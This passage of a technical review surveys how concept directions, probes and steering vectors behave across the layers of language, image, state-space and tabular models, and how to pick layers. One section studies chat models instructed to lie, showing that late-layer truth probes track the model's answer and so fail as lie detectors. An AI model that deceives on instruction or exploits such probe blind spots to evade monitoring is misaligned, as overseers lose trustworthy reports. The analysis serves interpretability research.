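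The evidence that independent concepts are perpendicular is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues point out that random concepts are also almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. The steering results can't settle this. In one, the male-to-female vector left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, but by the formula above, that change equals α times the causal inner product of the sex direction with u_King − u_king, so the experiment measures the same near-zero product again. The finding that paired words share a direction is better supported, because random pairs did not share one.

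*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

### Why training makes the differences parallel

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives from the training objective why "queen" minus "king" should be parallel to "woman" minus "man". In its simplified model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies both the text and the next token, and the text determines only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it refers to a man or a woman.

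Consider texts that leave sex open, and suppose the model has learned that the odds of female against male are the same in all of them, whatever the other concepts are. Then

h·(u_queen − u_king) = h·(u_woman − u_man)

for every such h. Two vectors that have the same dot product with all these activations can differ only in directions that none of the activations reach, so within the space of those activations the two differences are equal. The condition is strict, since in real text the odds of "queen" against "king" need not match those of "woman" against "man".

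A second argument, about texts that determine the concept, does not need this condition. If the text makes clear that the person is a woman, the probability of "king" should be almost zero, so the log ratio should be as large as possible. Gradient descent can keep reducing the loss by making u_queen − u_king longer. Earlier work proved that the direction of such a growing vector converges to the one that separates texts about a woman from texts about a man by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the activations of the texts, not on the word pair, so the differences for all pairs converge to it. If the activations are trained at the same time, the difference between the activations of the two kinds of text also converges to this direction.

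The proof covers only one concept at a time and a simplified loss. The part about joint training also assumes the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Simulations suggest the result is more general. With three to seven concepts related at random, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In Llama 2-7B, Jiang and colleagues compared the last activations for the same sentences in two languages. The differences between these activations were closer to the matching word directions than to others, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

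The theory thus predicts linear structure in the final layer, where many probing studies found worse results than in the middle layers. The final layers have many linear directions, but these correspond to output words. This also explains why Gangloff's concept vectors matched the words for their concepts best near the output.

### Why the proofs stop at the last layer

At an earlier layer, the log ratio is

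log [P(A) / P(B)] = R(h)·(u_A − u_B)

where R stands for everything the remaining layers do, including what they bring in from other tokens. The softmax sum still cancels, but R isn't linear, so the log ratio need not follow the projection of h on any fixed direction.

For example, an earlier layer might store sex in one number that is 0 for male and either 1 or −1 for female. Two neurons can turn this number x into ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is 0 for male and 1 for female. The last layer has a perfect linear direction for sex, but the earlier layer has none because the male examples lie between two groups of female ones. The training loss would be the same if the earlier layer had stored 0 for male and 1 for female.

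Park and colleagues write that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. Linear structure in those layers therefore needs either its own measurements or a different theory. Lampinen and colleagues mention one possible explanation for truth directions, which researchers have tested only in artificial settings. A truth direction may form because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

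### From the question to the answer

If early activations are organised by the input and the last activation by the output, there should be a depth where the output takes over. Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for this depth in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*. They used 144 prompts such as "Two months from March is", combining twelve starting months with twelve intervals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95% of them correctly, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

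At the token for the starting month, they added to the activations the difference between the average activations for two starting months. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, they added the difference between the average activations for two predicted months. They then measured how far the scores shifted towards the answer they wanted.

If the model answers correctly, each month is the answer to twelve prompts, which contain each starting month once and each interval once. Subtracting the average for one predicted month from the average for another therefore cancels anything that the starting month or the interval contributes on its own, leaving a direction for the answer.

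| What they changed | At the starting month | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and length, by adding a vector | Works in the first two thirds of the layers | Works in the last third |
| Direction only | No effect at any layer | Works in the last third |
| Length only | No effect at any layer | No effect at any layer |

Adding a vector at the interval token also worked only in the first two thirds of the layers, so the result doesn't depend on the input and the answer both being months.

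The switch at two thirds is partly about which token holds the information. By then, attention has presumably copied the starting month to the last token, so changing it at the starting month's token comes too late. This doesn't mean the month's direction at that token has become less stable. The failure of the direction-only change at the starting month is also hard to interpret, because the change replaced the token's whole direction with an average one, which could have erased other information the model needed.

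A separate measurement on ordinary text gives better evidence that the geometry itself changes. Haim and McNamee took 1,000 short and 1,000 long passages from Wikipedia and compared activations at different tokens near the end. For each pair of activations, they measured the angle between them and how much the model's next-token predictions differed. The two measures were unrelated in early layers but positively correlated in the last third, where activations that pointed in similar directions tended to lead to similar predictions. The ordinary distance between activations showed no stable relation to the predictions, and neither did the angles when they shuffled the words.

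Length probably matters so little because of the final step. Haim and McNamee point out that, without rescaling, a longer last activation would multiply all scores by the same factor, which would make the model more confident but couldn't change which token scores highest. In models that rescale the last activation, its length doesn't affect confidence either.

### What the last layers remove

The final multiplication is also a reason to remove old features from the residual stream. A feature has no effect on a feed-forward neuron in the middle of the network if the neuron gives it no weight, but the unembedding matrix multiplies the whole activation. If an old feature leaves a component r in the stream, it changes the score of each token y by r·u_y, whether or not the feature is still relevant. Since layers can only add to the stream, removing r requires adding something close to −r.

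Lad and colleagues propose that this happens in the last stage of their framework, residual sharpening, where neurons that suppress tokens are most common. In all 11 models they measured, the feed-forward parts also write the longest vectors near the end. The suppressing neurons might delete old features, rule out impossible tokens, or adjust the prediction's confidence. In some Pythia models, the logit-lens prediction becomes less certain in the final layers, so "sharpening" can also mean reducing overconfidence.

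This could explain why some concepts are harder to read at the end of a model than a few layers earlier, as Gangloff found for mathematical concepts in a 28-layer model. The link is plausible but unproven, because Lad and colleagues inferred the neurons' role from their effect on token scores and did not follow any concept direction through the last layers. It also wouldn't apply to concepts that the next word expresses, such as refusal, because removing them wouldn't help the model predict that word.

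### A truth direction that reverses

An experiment on truth directions shows how this reorganisation can affect a probe. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. One system prompt led the model to answer honestly, and 156 others told it in different ways to lie. Using only the trials in which the model did as instructed, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at each layer, separately for honest and lying prompts. They then took the cosine between the two directions.

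In the early layers, where true and false statements separate, the two directions were almost parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, they began to diverge around layer 9, then became perpendicular, and were almost opposite in the late layers.

To summarise the change in one number, Yang and colleagues use the largest drop in the cosine from any layer in the first half to any layer in the second half:

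r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ), with i in the first half and j in the second

A complete reversal from 1 to −1 gives r = 2. They tested r by shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data gave a drop at least as large as the observed one.

| Task | Prompts | Average r | Shuffles with at least as large a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 148 | 1.45 | under 0.01% |
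| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 97 | 1.16 | 63% |
| Saying where an object is from another person's side of the table | 20 | 1.40 | under 0.01% |
| Control: questions the model usually gets wrong | 20 | 0.88 | 0.03% |

In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other, and the model must answer from Alice's view in one condition and from Bob's in the other. The direction separates left from right instead of true from false, so the reversal isn't specific to lying.

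The numbers are less clear-cut than the description "nearly opposite" suggests. A cosine can't start above 1, so an average drop of 1.45 guarantees only that the lowest late cosine averages −0.45 or less, which is an angle of at least 117°. Because r is calculated from the most favourable pair of layers, noise also raises it, and even the control scores 0.88. For agreement with a mistaken user, shuffled labels usually did at least as well as the real ones. The user's opinion in that task is also always wrong, so every true statement comes with the word "False" in the prompt and every false one with "True", which could affect the direction by itself.

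### Has the truth turned, or has the answer taken over?

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to follow the instruction. But the cosine would also reverse if the representation of the fact never turned. Suppose an activation has one component for whether the statement is true, with size p, and a perpendicular one for whether the model is about to answer "True", with size q. Under honest prompts the two always agree, and in successful lies they always disagree. The difference in means is then proportional to (p, q) for honest prompts and (p, −q) for lying ones, and the cosine between them is

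(p² − q²) / (p² + q²)

The cosine is close to 1 when the fact component dominates, 0 when the two components are equal, and close to −1 when the answer component dominates. As the answer component grows across the layers, the cosine falls from 1 towards −1 without any change in the fact component. At a cosine of −0.45, the fact component is still present, but the answer component is about 1.6 times as large.

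Suppose p = 2 and q = 1 at a middle layer, and p = 1 and q = 2 at a late one. If a researcher fits a difference-in-means probe on honest prompts only, its direction is (2, 1) at the middle layer and (1, 2) at the late one. A positive reading means "true".

| | Middle activation | Middle reading | Late activation | Late reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, true statement | (2, 1) | 5 | (1, 2) | 5 |
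| Honest, false statement | (−2, −1) | −5 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Lying, true statement | (2, −1) | 3 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Lying, false statement | (−2, 1) | −3 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The middle probe classifies every prompt correctly, while the late probe is right on honest prompts but wrong on every lying prompt. The late probe would be useless as a lie detector because its reading always matches the answer the model is about to output. If the researcher also included lying prompts in the training data, a late probe could learn the direction (1, 0), which classifies all four cases correctly.

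Accuracy within each condition can't show whether a classifier detects the truth of a statement or only the model's answer. Yang and colleagues found that classifiers separated true from false statements well under both kinds of prompt. But in the trials they kept, the answer is always the reverse of the truth when the model lies, so a classifier that uses only the answer would do equally well.

The control doesn't decide between the two explanations either. It consists of questions the model got wrong in at least eight of ten attempts, so the model mostly gave the reverse of the true answer there too. If the late layers represent the model's answer, the directions for known and unknown questions should start out unrelated, because the model doesn't know the fact, and end up opposed. A drop of 0.88 would fit this. But Yang and colleagues saw no consistent change from aligned to opposite directions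 in the control, and the activations formed curves that a single direction describes poorly.

Failed lies, in which the model answers truthfully despite the instruction, are a better test because the answer and the fact agree, so the two directions should stay parallel. The average r was lower for failed lies (1.03) than for successful ones (1.45), but still far from zero. The failed-lie average comes from only six prompts, and r is never close to zero in these data, so it is hard to tell how much of it is noise. The instruction to lie may also have its own effect. Yang and colleagues found a direction along which failed and successful lies looked alike and differed from honest answers.

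### What the head-patching experiment shows

Yang and colleagues also looked for the parts of Llama that produce the lie. They ran the model on an honest prompt, replaced the output of individual attention heads with their average output under lying prompts, and measured how far the scores for "True" and "False" shifted. Most heads had almost no effect, and the few with a large effect were mainly in layers 13 to 15.

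Replacing a few of these heads together reproduced most of the effect on the answer and turned the honest run's truth direction towards the lying run's. Replacing the same number of random heads barely changed the answer or the direction.

As Yang and colleagues note, this does not show that the rotation causes the lie. The same heads may cause both. We would expect this if late activations contain a component for the answer, because any change that makes the model lie must also change that component. To test whether the rotation matters, a researcher would have to prevent it without otherwise disturbing those heads and see whether the model still lied.

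The heads are in layers 13 to 15, just before the middle of the network, and the directions begin to separate even earlier, so the answer can start to take over well before the final layers. In the month task, it took over only after two thirds of the depth, plausibly because counting months takes more computation than reversing a known fact. A probe at half the depth may therefore avoid reading the answer in one task but already read it in another.

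### Directions that change during a conversation

The conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied are harder to explain in this way. The researchers supplied "Yes" or "No" answers to questions, read the activations while the model processed those answers, and tested whether a direction separated factual answers from non-factual ones. The factual answer was "Yes" for half of the questions, so the direction couldn't just represent the word.

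They found that a direction fitted on questions alone reversed, much as happened with lying prompts. After an instruction to treat the day as "opposite day", with two examples, Gemma 3 27B answered only 12% of basic factual questions correctly, down from 99%, and non-factual answers moved to the factual end of the direction. When they added opposite-day prompts to the training data, the resulting direction did not reverse. So the model still represented which answer was factual while it gave the other one, as the two-component example suggests. The comparison with Yang and colleagues is indirect, because their activations come from a different model and a different point in the text.

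Yet even this direction reversed on the topic of a conversation, and the model's own answers changed as well:

| Questions | Correct without a conversation | Correct after a conversation on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras, which one conversation credits with spiritual power | 78% | 0% |

The model still answered 95% of basic factual questions correctly after both conversations.

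The reversal seems to follow the role the model plays. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the activations switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science fiction stories, one of them about a language model that becomes conscious, had a much weaker effect. After one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the activations moved partway back. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the direction tracks what is true for the current role rather than a lasting belief.

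Late directions can seem unstable for two reasons. Under lying prompts, the main reason is that the researcher labels the examples by the fact, while the activations are increasingly organised by the answer. If we label Yang and colleagues' successful lies by the answer instead, the true and false labels swap and every cosine changes sign. The directions are then almost opposite in the early layers and almost parallel in the late ones, so by this measure the late layers are more stable. Relabelling doesn't remove the reversal in the conversations, where the direction had already passed the test with reversed answers. That reversal also appears throughout the layers where factuality is readable, not just at the end of the network.

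The steering results from these conversations fit this distinction. Lampinen and colleagues added a vector that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras before the conversation about them, but more likely to answer "No" afterwards. Steering had roughly the same effect before and after the conversation about consciousness. At the last layer, a vector that favours "Yes" over "No" does so in every text, although rescaling flattens the effect. A reversal like the one for chakras must therefore come from how later layers process the added vector.

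## Whether the pattern holds in other kinds of network

If the training objective shapes the last layers of language models, it should do the same in other networks. A network trained to name the object in a photograph should have its clearest directions for objects in its last layers. One trained to predict pixels should have them earlier, because its last layers have to produce colours.

### Image classifiers improve up to the last layer

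Alain and Bengio tested ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, by training a probe to predict the same classes after each of its 16 blocks of layers. The probe's error rate was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. The error fell from 77% to 51% between the eighth and thirteenth blocks, which all have 1,024 channels, so the larger number of channels in later blocks, which gives their probes more inputs, can't be the main reason for the decline.

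Later layers put the information about the photograph into a form that a linear classifier can use. They can't add any information, since each layer works only on what it receives from the one before. Alain and Bengio explain that the training loss requires linear separability only at the last layer, so any that appears earlier is a by-product. Some of it arises even without training, since layers with random weights reduced the probe error from 8% to 2% in a small network for handwritten digits.

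The best layers can lie slightly earlier for classes the network wasn't trained to predict. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks three or four layers whose activations together predict a set of labels well, while penalising redundancy between them. In DeiT, a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the method chose layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0) for recognising car models and 8 to 10 for bird species. This fits the explanation, although a search for complementary layers doesn't show which single layer is best.

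### Networks that predict pixels peak earlier

iGPT, from 2020, is a transformer that treats an image like a text. As *Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners* (2023) describes, it lines up the pixels in one long sequence and predicts each from the ones before it.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared iGPT with three other large image models. For a given image, they found the ten images with the closest activations at an early, a middle and a late layer. They checked whether these neighbours had similar colours, edges or textures, and whether people had given them the same names.

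| Model | Objective | Neighbours with similar colours, edges or textures | Neighbours with the same names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and ConvNeXt | Classify images | Fewer in late layers | More with depth |
| DINOv2 | Learn from images without labels | Roughly constant | More with depth |
| iGPT | Predict the next pixel | Most in the middle, slightly fewer later | Few, with a peak in the middle |

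ViT and iGPT are both transformers, but their late layers keep different information. ViT, the classifier, drops colour and texture once they are no longer needed for classification, while iGPT drops the content of the image before it outputs a pixel. The two models also differ in size and training data, so their training objectives may not fully explain the difference.

Distances between activations understate how much iGPT represents. *BEiT* (2021) lists 65% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for a linear probe on a single layer of a version of iGPT with the same number of parameters, 1.36 billion. Directions for image content therefore exist, even though colour has more influence on which images are close together. When Mahaut and Baroni trained probes on three other image collections, accuracy started to fall about halfway through iGPT but kept improving with depth in the other models.

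Other networks that generate images or video show the same pattern as iGPT. *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) describes a transformer that predicts compressed pieces of an image. Its probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell in the last few. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy also peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, but rose steadily through the layers of four vision transformers trained with other objectives. Batra and colleagues list similar reports for networks that add colour to black-and-white photographs and for Toto, a video model whose intermediate layers worked best for classification, tracking and robotics.

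Two of the four models with rising accuracy look like exceptions, because they also learn to reconstruct images. MAE fills in the pixels of hidden patches, yet its last layers give the highest accuracy. The likely reason is that MAE produces pixels with a separate decoder, which researchers discard after training. The last layer they probe was therefore in the middle of the network during training.

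BEiT is harder to explain because it predicts codes for hidden patches directly from its last layer, so its probe accuracy should peak earlier. Skean and colleagues found instead that accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. BEiT's developers did probe a middle layer, following iGPT, but that choice is only weak evidence of a peak there, so BEiT may be a real exception.

Batra and colleagues also argue that models trained on large and varied collections spread useful information over more layers. Their main example is CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. For car models, their method chose CLIP's layers 4 to 6 of 12. But the method chose layers 8 to 10 for bird species, and for DINOv2, which also learned from a very large collection, it included the last layer in both tasks. CLIP's training objective also differs from those of the other models, so the data may not be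 the cause.

### When the next layer is completely different

When a concept is easy to read at one layer of a transformer, it is usually almost as easy to read at the layers next to it. Mahaut and Baroni found that this can fail in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that builds each feature from a small neighbourhood of the image. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each ImageNet class at every layer. For pizza, accuracy reached 100% early in the network, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then repeatedly jumped back up. Different classes were easiest to read at different layers.

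The researchers compared models by the standard deviation of the changes in accuracy from one layer to the next, which was 0.395 for pizza in ConvNeXt and 0.080 for bloodhounds in iGPT. These are examples of a rough and a smooth curve rather than averages, but many more classes had rough curves in ConvNeXt than in ViT or iGPT.

The jumps are probably exaggerated. The probes used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, and Mahaut and Baroni kept a tenth of the images for testing. With about five test images of pizza, one mistake changes the score a lot. When they trained a single probe to distinguish all the classes in a dataset, ConvNeXt's curve was much smoother. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, though, since the probes for ViT and iGPT had the same number of images. ConvNeXt's layers also predicted each other's nearest neighbours erratically, and using 100,000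 images didn't change this.

Mahaut and Baroni suggest that convolution causes the jumps because it combines only local features, whereas attention can draw on the whole image at every layer. But two ConvNeXt models trained with other objectives changed more smoothly than the classifier, though less smoothly than transformers, so training also matters. ConvNeXt has residual connections, so these don't guarantee smoothness. In a network with such jumps, good accuracy at one layer doesn't imply good accuracy at the next, and an average over all classes can hide the problem.

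### Mamba and BERT

Language models without attention provide another test, because they are trained on the same objective as GPT-style transformers but have a different architecture. Mamba, a state-space model, passes information between tokens through a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token, and it adds each layer's output to a residual stream.

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) compared 21 transformers, state-space and other recurrent models, and hybrids of the two. They gave each model a long prompt and asked for one item in it, either the value paired with a key or the answer to a question, which was in one of 13 documents. They then used a probe on the last token to predict the item's position in the prompt. The table gives the probe's average accuracy in percent, excluding the one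 model that was much larger than the rest.

| | Key: best layer | Key: last layer | Document: best layer | Document: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (5) | 94.2 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 40.9 |
| State-space and other recurrent models (9) | 65.0 | 49.5 | 43.1 | 28.9 |
| Hybrids (6) | 99.0 | 92.9 | 60.1 | 40.4 |

Probe accuracy peaked before the last layer in all 42 combinations of model and task. In 35 of them, the peak fell between one third and two thirds of the depth, compared with about 14 if the best layer were random. On the first task, transformers and recurrent models lost almost the same amount of accuracy between their best and last layers, 15.8 and 15.5 points. The training objective explains this drop well, since the model has to output the item itself and not its position. Architecture has more effect on how much the probe can read than on the size of the drop. Recurrent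 models did especially badly when the item was in the middle of the prompt.

Steering also works best in the middle layers of recurrent models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) added difference-in-means vectors to two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, and to two transformers. The effect was greatest in the middle layers of all four. It was modest in the smaller models. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer with the same pretraining data, and it barely affected sycophancy in either.

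Results from Mamba also cast doubt on the idea that middle layers work well because they compress their input. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear dip in entropy in the middle layers of Pythia, a transformer, but a much flatter curve in Mamba. Using the best layer instead of the last still raised the average score on 32 text-embedding tasks by 4.0 points in Mamba (from 46.9% to 50.9%) and by 3.5 in Pythia (from 49.8% to 53.3%). Earlier layers can therefore outperform the last one without a strong dip in entropy.

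BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing tokens using the whole text at once. Its entropy stays high at all layers. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study of word properties, the best layer was more often among the last ones in BERT-like models than in next-token models. One reason may be that BERT only has to predict the missing tokens, whereas a next-token model has to turn every token's activation into a prediction of a different token.

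The training objective doesn't determine the whole profile. ModernBERT and the original BERT both learn by filling in missing tokens, but Batra and colleagues' method chose layers ranging from 1 to 21 in the 22-layer ModernBERT and only from 6 to 11 in the 12-layer BERT.

Even among next-token models, the change at the last layer can be abrupt or gradual. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, measured the share of texts whose nearest neighbour stayed the same from one late layer to the next. At the step into the last layer, this share fell by between 0.31 and 0.59 in three small transformers, but only by about 0.1 in Mamba and by even less in a fourth transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The study used only 160 short texts at a time, but it suggests that the training objective determines what the last layer must produce, but not how abruptly the representations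 change to produce it.

### Models for tables

Tabular foundation models are transformers that predict a missing column of a table. They receive some rows with labels, such as patients with a known diagnosis, and predict the labels of other rows without further training. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six of these models on 49 classification datasets.

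Like image classifiers, these models are trained to predict a label, and the distance between rows of different classes generally kept growing until the last layer. But when Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer, the decoders predicted well after only a few layers. The model's own decoder, which is designed for the last layer's format, worked only later. The tuned lens and the logit lens differ in the same way in language models.

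They describe four stages that resemble those Lad and colleagues proposed for language models, but with different proportions:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Latent mapping | The first layers turn the encoded table into a form that later layers can use |
| Feature engineering and labelling | Classes separate, and separate decoders improve rapidly |
| Prediction ensembling | The model's own decoder catches up (clear in only two of the six models) |
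| Prediction calibration | The confidence of the predictions changes |

In the tabular models, as in language models, skipping an early layer did the most damage, while skipping the last layer mattered less. Two models that process the table more thoroughly before the first transformer layer depended less on that layer, which supports the view that early layers are special because they have to finish encoding the input. The tabular models were also more sensitive to swapping layers than language models are.

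To test whether directions persist, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a probe at one layer and applied it, unchanged, at others. Probes worked better on layers after the one they were trained on than on layers before it, so later layers seem to keep the old directions and add new ones. In another experiment, a small model that ran a single layer six times performed almost as well as one with six different layers. Reusing a layer this way requires its output to be in a form it can also take as input, which would be difficult if the directions changed completely at every step.

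### Does the useful band move with model size?

A researcher who knows the best layer of a small model could look for the best layer of a larger one at the same layer number or the same relative depth. Hoang and colleagues' results allow a rough test of these two approaches, because they include four pairs of models from the same family, and the larger model in each pair has a third more layers.

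| Family | Number of layers | Best layer for keys | Best layer for documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 24 → 32 | 12 → 16 | 9 → 13 |
| Pythia | 24 → 32 | 10 → 15 | 9 → 11 |
| Mamba | 48 → 64 | 27 → 41 | 24 → 36 |
| Mamba2 | 48 → 64 | 23 → 26 | 12 → 10 |

Relative depth predicts the larger model's best layer better than layer number does in six of the eight cases. Its average error is 2.9 layers, compared with 5.8 for layer number. Both exceptions are Mamba2. Relative depth also works better between architectures. Mamba has twice as many layers as a Pythia model of similar size, and its best layers have much higher numbers. As a share of total depth, they are only somewhat later (50 to 64%, compared with 34 to 47% in Pythia).

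Results from image models are similar and cover a wider range of depths. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that in next-pixel models with 8 to 64 layers, probes generally performed best on the middle-to-late layers. A fixed layer number can't describe this pattern, because layer 6 is late in the 8-layer model and near the input of the 64-layer one.

Relative depth is still only a starting point. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in Hoang and colleagues' comparison, read document positions best at 86% of its depth, later than any other model. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points at the last layer, compared with an average of 27 points in the smaller transformers. Larger models might keep such information into later layers, but this is one model with its own training data. Models in a family also get wider as they get deeper, so these comparisons can't separate the effect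 of depth from that of size.

### Objective or architecture?

The training objective best explains which properties remain easy to read in the final layers. Class directions last in networks that output classes but fade in those that output pixels, and an item's position fades in language models with and without attention. The architecture seems to have more influence on how smoothly representations change from layer to layer and how much the first layers have to compute. Neither conclusion comes from a fully controlled experiment, which would require training the same network on the same data with different objectives, and then different networks with one objective. Hoang and colleagues propose the second comparison for attention and recurrence.

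Most of these studies fit a new probe at every layer, so they can't test whether directions stay the same across layers. The transferred probes in tabular models are the main exception. The slow rotation of concept directions and their stable arrangement have therefore been found only in language transformers, and it is still unknown whether either holds in image classifiers or Mamba.

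## How to choose a layer and test the direction found there

The most direct way to find the best layer for a particular model, concept and purpose is to sweep across the layers, estimating a direction at each one and scoring it on held-out data. Several methods use less compute by estimating the best layer from the activations alone.

### A sweep on held-out data

A sweep needs separate examples for estimating the directions, choosing the layer, and measuring how well the chosen layer works. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 300, 50 and 50 examples in these three steps for each of five behaviours, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. It tested 22 layers at five steering strengths in each of three chat models, or 110 runs per model and behaviour.

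A coarse scan can reduce the number of steered runs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first steers at every layer with strengths of −1 and 1, and finds the layer where the two results differ most. It then tests strengths from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5, at the nine layers centred on that one. In a 32-layer model, this takes 118 steered runs instead of 256. However, a layer that works only at high strength could fall outside the nine.

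### Why the winning layer looks better than it is

Picking the layer with the highest of many noisy scores favours layers that scored well by chance. Suppose a model has 40 layers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher estimates each layer's accuracy from 100 examples. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning layer will appear to be about 88% accurate.

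If the layers really differ, the winner is partly better and partly lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement for unbiased measurements as

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the 2.16 from above. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise one of 4, then σ is 5 and h² is 9/25.

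| | All layers equal | Layers truly differ |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy of the winning layer | 88% | 91% |
| True accuracy of the winning layer | 80% | 84% |
| True accuracy of the best layer | 80% | 86% |

In the second case, the sweep is worth doing because it gains 4 points over a random layer, but it appears to gain 11.

Scores at neighbouring layers are not independent, which reduces the bias. If 40 layers behaved like eight independent ones, κ would fall to 1.42. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, reports that this bias is largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties. All three are common in layer sweeps.

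*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured the bias from choosing a layer by its test score, in networks trained on recordings of brain activity. The layer that scored highest on the test data beat the layer chosen on separate validation data by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191, on a test score from 0 to 1. In 9 of 36 comparisons, the chosen layer appeared to beat the network's output layer under one method of choosing but not the other.

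The bias can also be negligible. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) chose layers by cross-validation, then repeated the whole procedure with an outer set of examples that never influenced the choice. The original scores were too high by at most 0.010. A single split can still give a good score by chance, so *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) repeated the choice of layer and strength over five random splits.

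### Predicting the best layer before steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed the Linear Accessibility Profile, which uses the logit lens. For prompts with a known one-token answer, it records

A(l) = share of prompts where the answer has the highest score in U · norm(hₗ)

and recommends the layer with the highest A. Each prompt needs only one pass through the model, while a sweep needs one pass for every layer. Billa estimates that the profile is about 30 times cheaper in a 32-layer model. The rank correlation between A and the effect of steering, across the layers of a model, was between 0.63 and 0.92.

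Billa added a vector to steer prompts about London towards "Paris". Adding it at the middle layer had no effect in Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B. Adding it at layer 22 of 26 made Gemma place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", and layer 13 of 16 worked in OLMo. Trained probes would not have identified these layers. In Gemma, the probes classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a task on continuing sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

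Always steering Gemma at its second-to-last layer would have worked almost as well. In five tasks, this achieved 79 to 100% of the best layer's effect, while the profile achieved at least 99.6%. The profile also had to exclude the last layer, which it would otherwise have chosen for geography questions, even though steering there had almost no effect. Hundia and colleagues point out that the profile can't handle behaviours that no single token expresses. It may be more useful for predicting whether steering towards a word will work at all. Across 24 pairs of words such as "Europe" and "Asia", the highest A at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect. Some of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers were near zero.

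Hundia and colleagues rank layers by how well the training examples separate along the difference in means, the same measure that Braun used to compare behaviours at one layer:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean projections of examples with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Computing d′ requires only the activations used to build the steering vectors. On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the full sweep's gain with five runs. Taking the three layers with the highest d′ and choosing the one that performed best on validation data achieved 97% with 15 runs.

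For longer generated text, the result depended on which activations the vectors were computed from. With activations averaged over a whole response, the top-ranked layer achieved 89% of the sweep's gain and the top three achieved 100%. With activations from the response's last token, the top-ranked layer achieved only 33%. Some of the success may come from the search range, which excluded the first ten layers. The researchers did not compare d′ with a random choice within that range.

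Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, use the agreement between examples instead. They give the model opposite instructions about a behaviour and take the difference between the two activations at the last token of the prompt. With 500 such differences dᵢ per layer, the score is

A(l) = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

If N differences each have length 1 and their mean has length m, the average cosine similarity between pairs is (Nm² − 1)/(N − 1), so there is no need to compare every pair. When N is large, a mean of length 0.5 gives an average of about 0.25.

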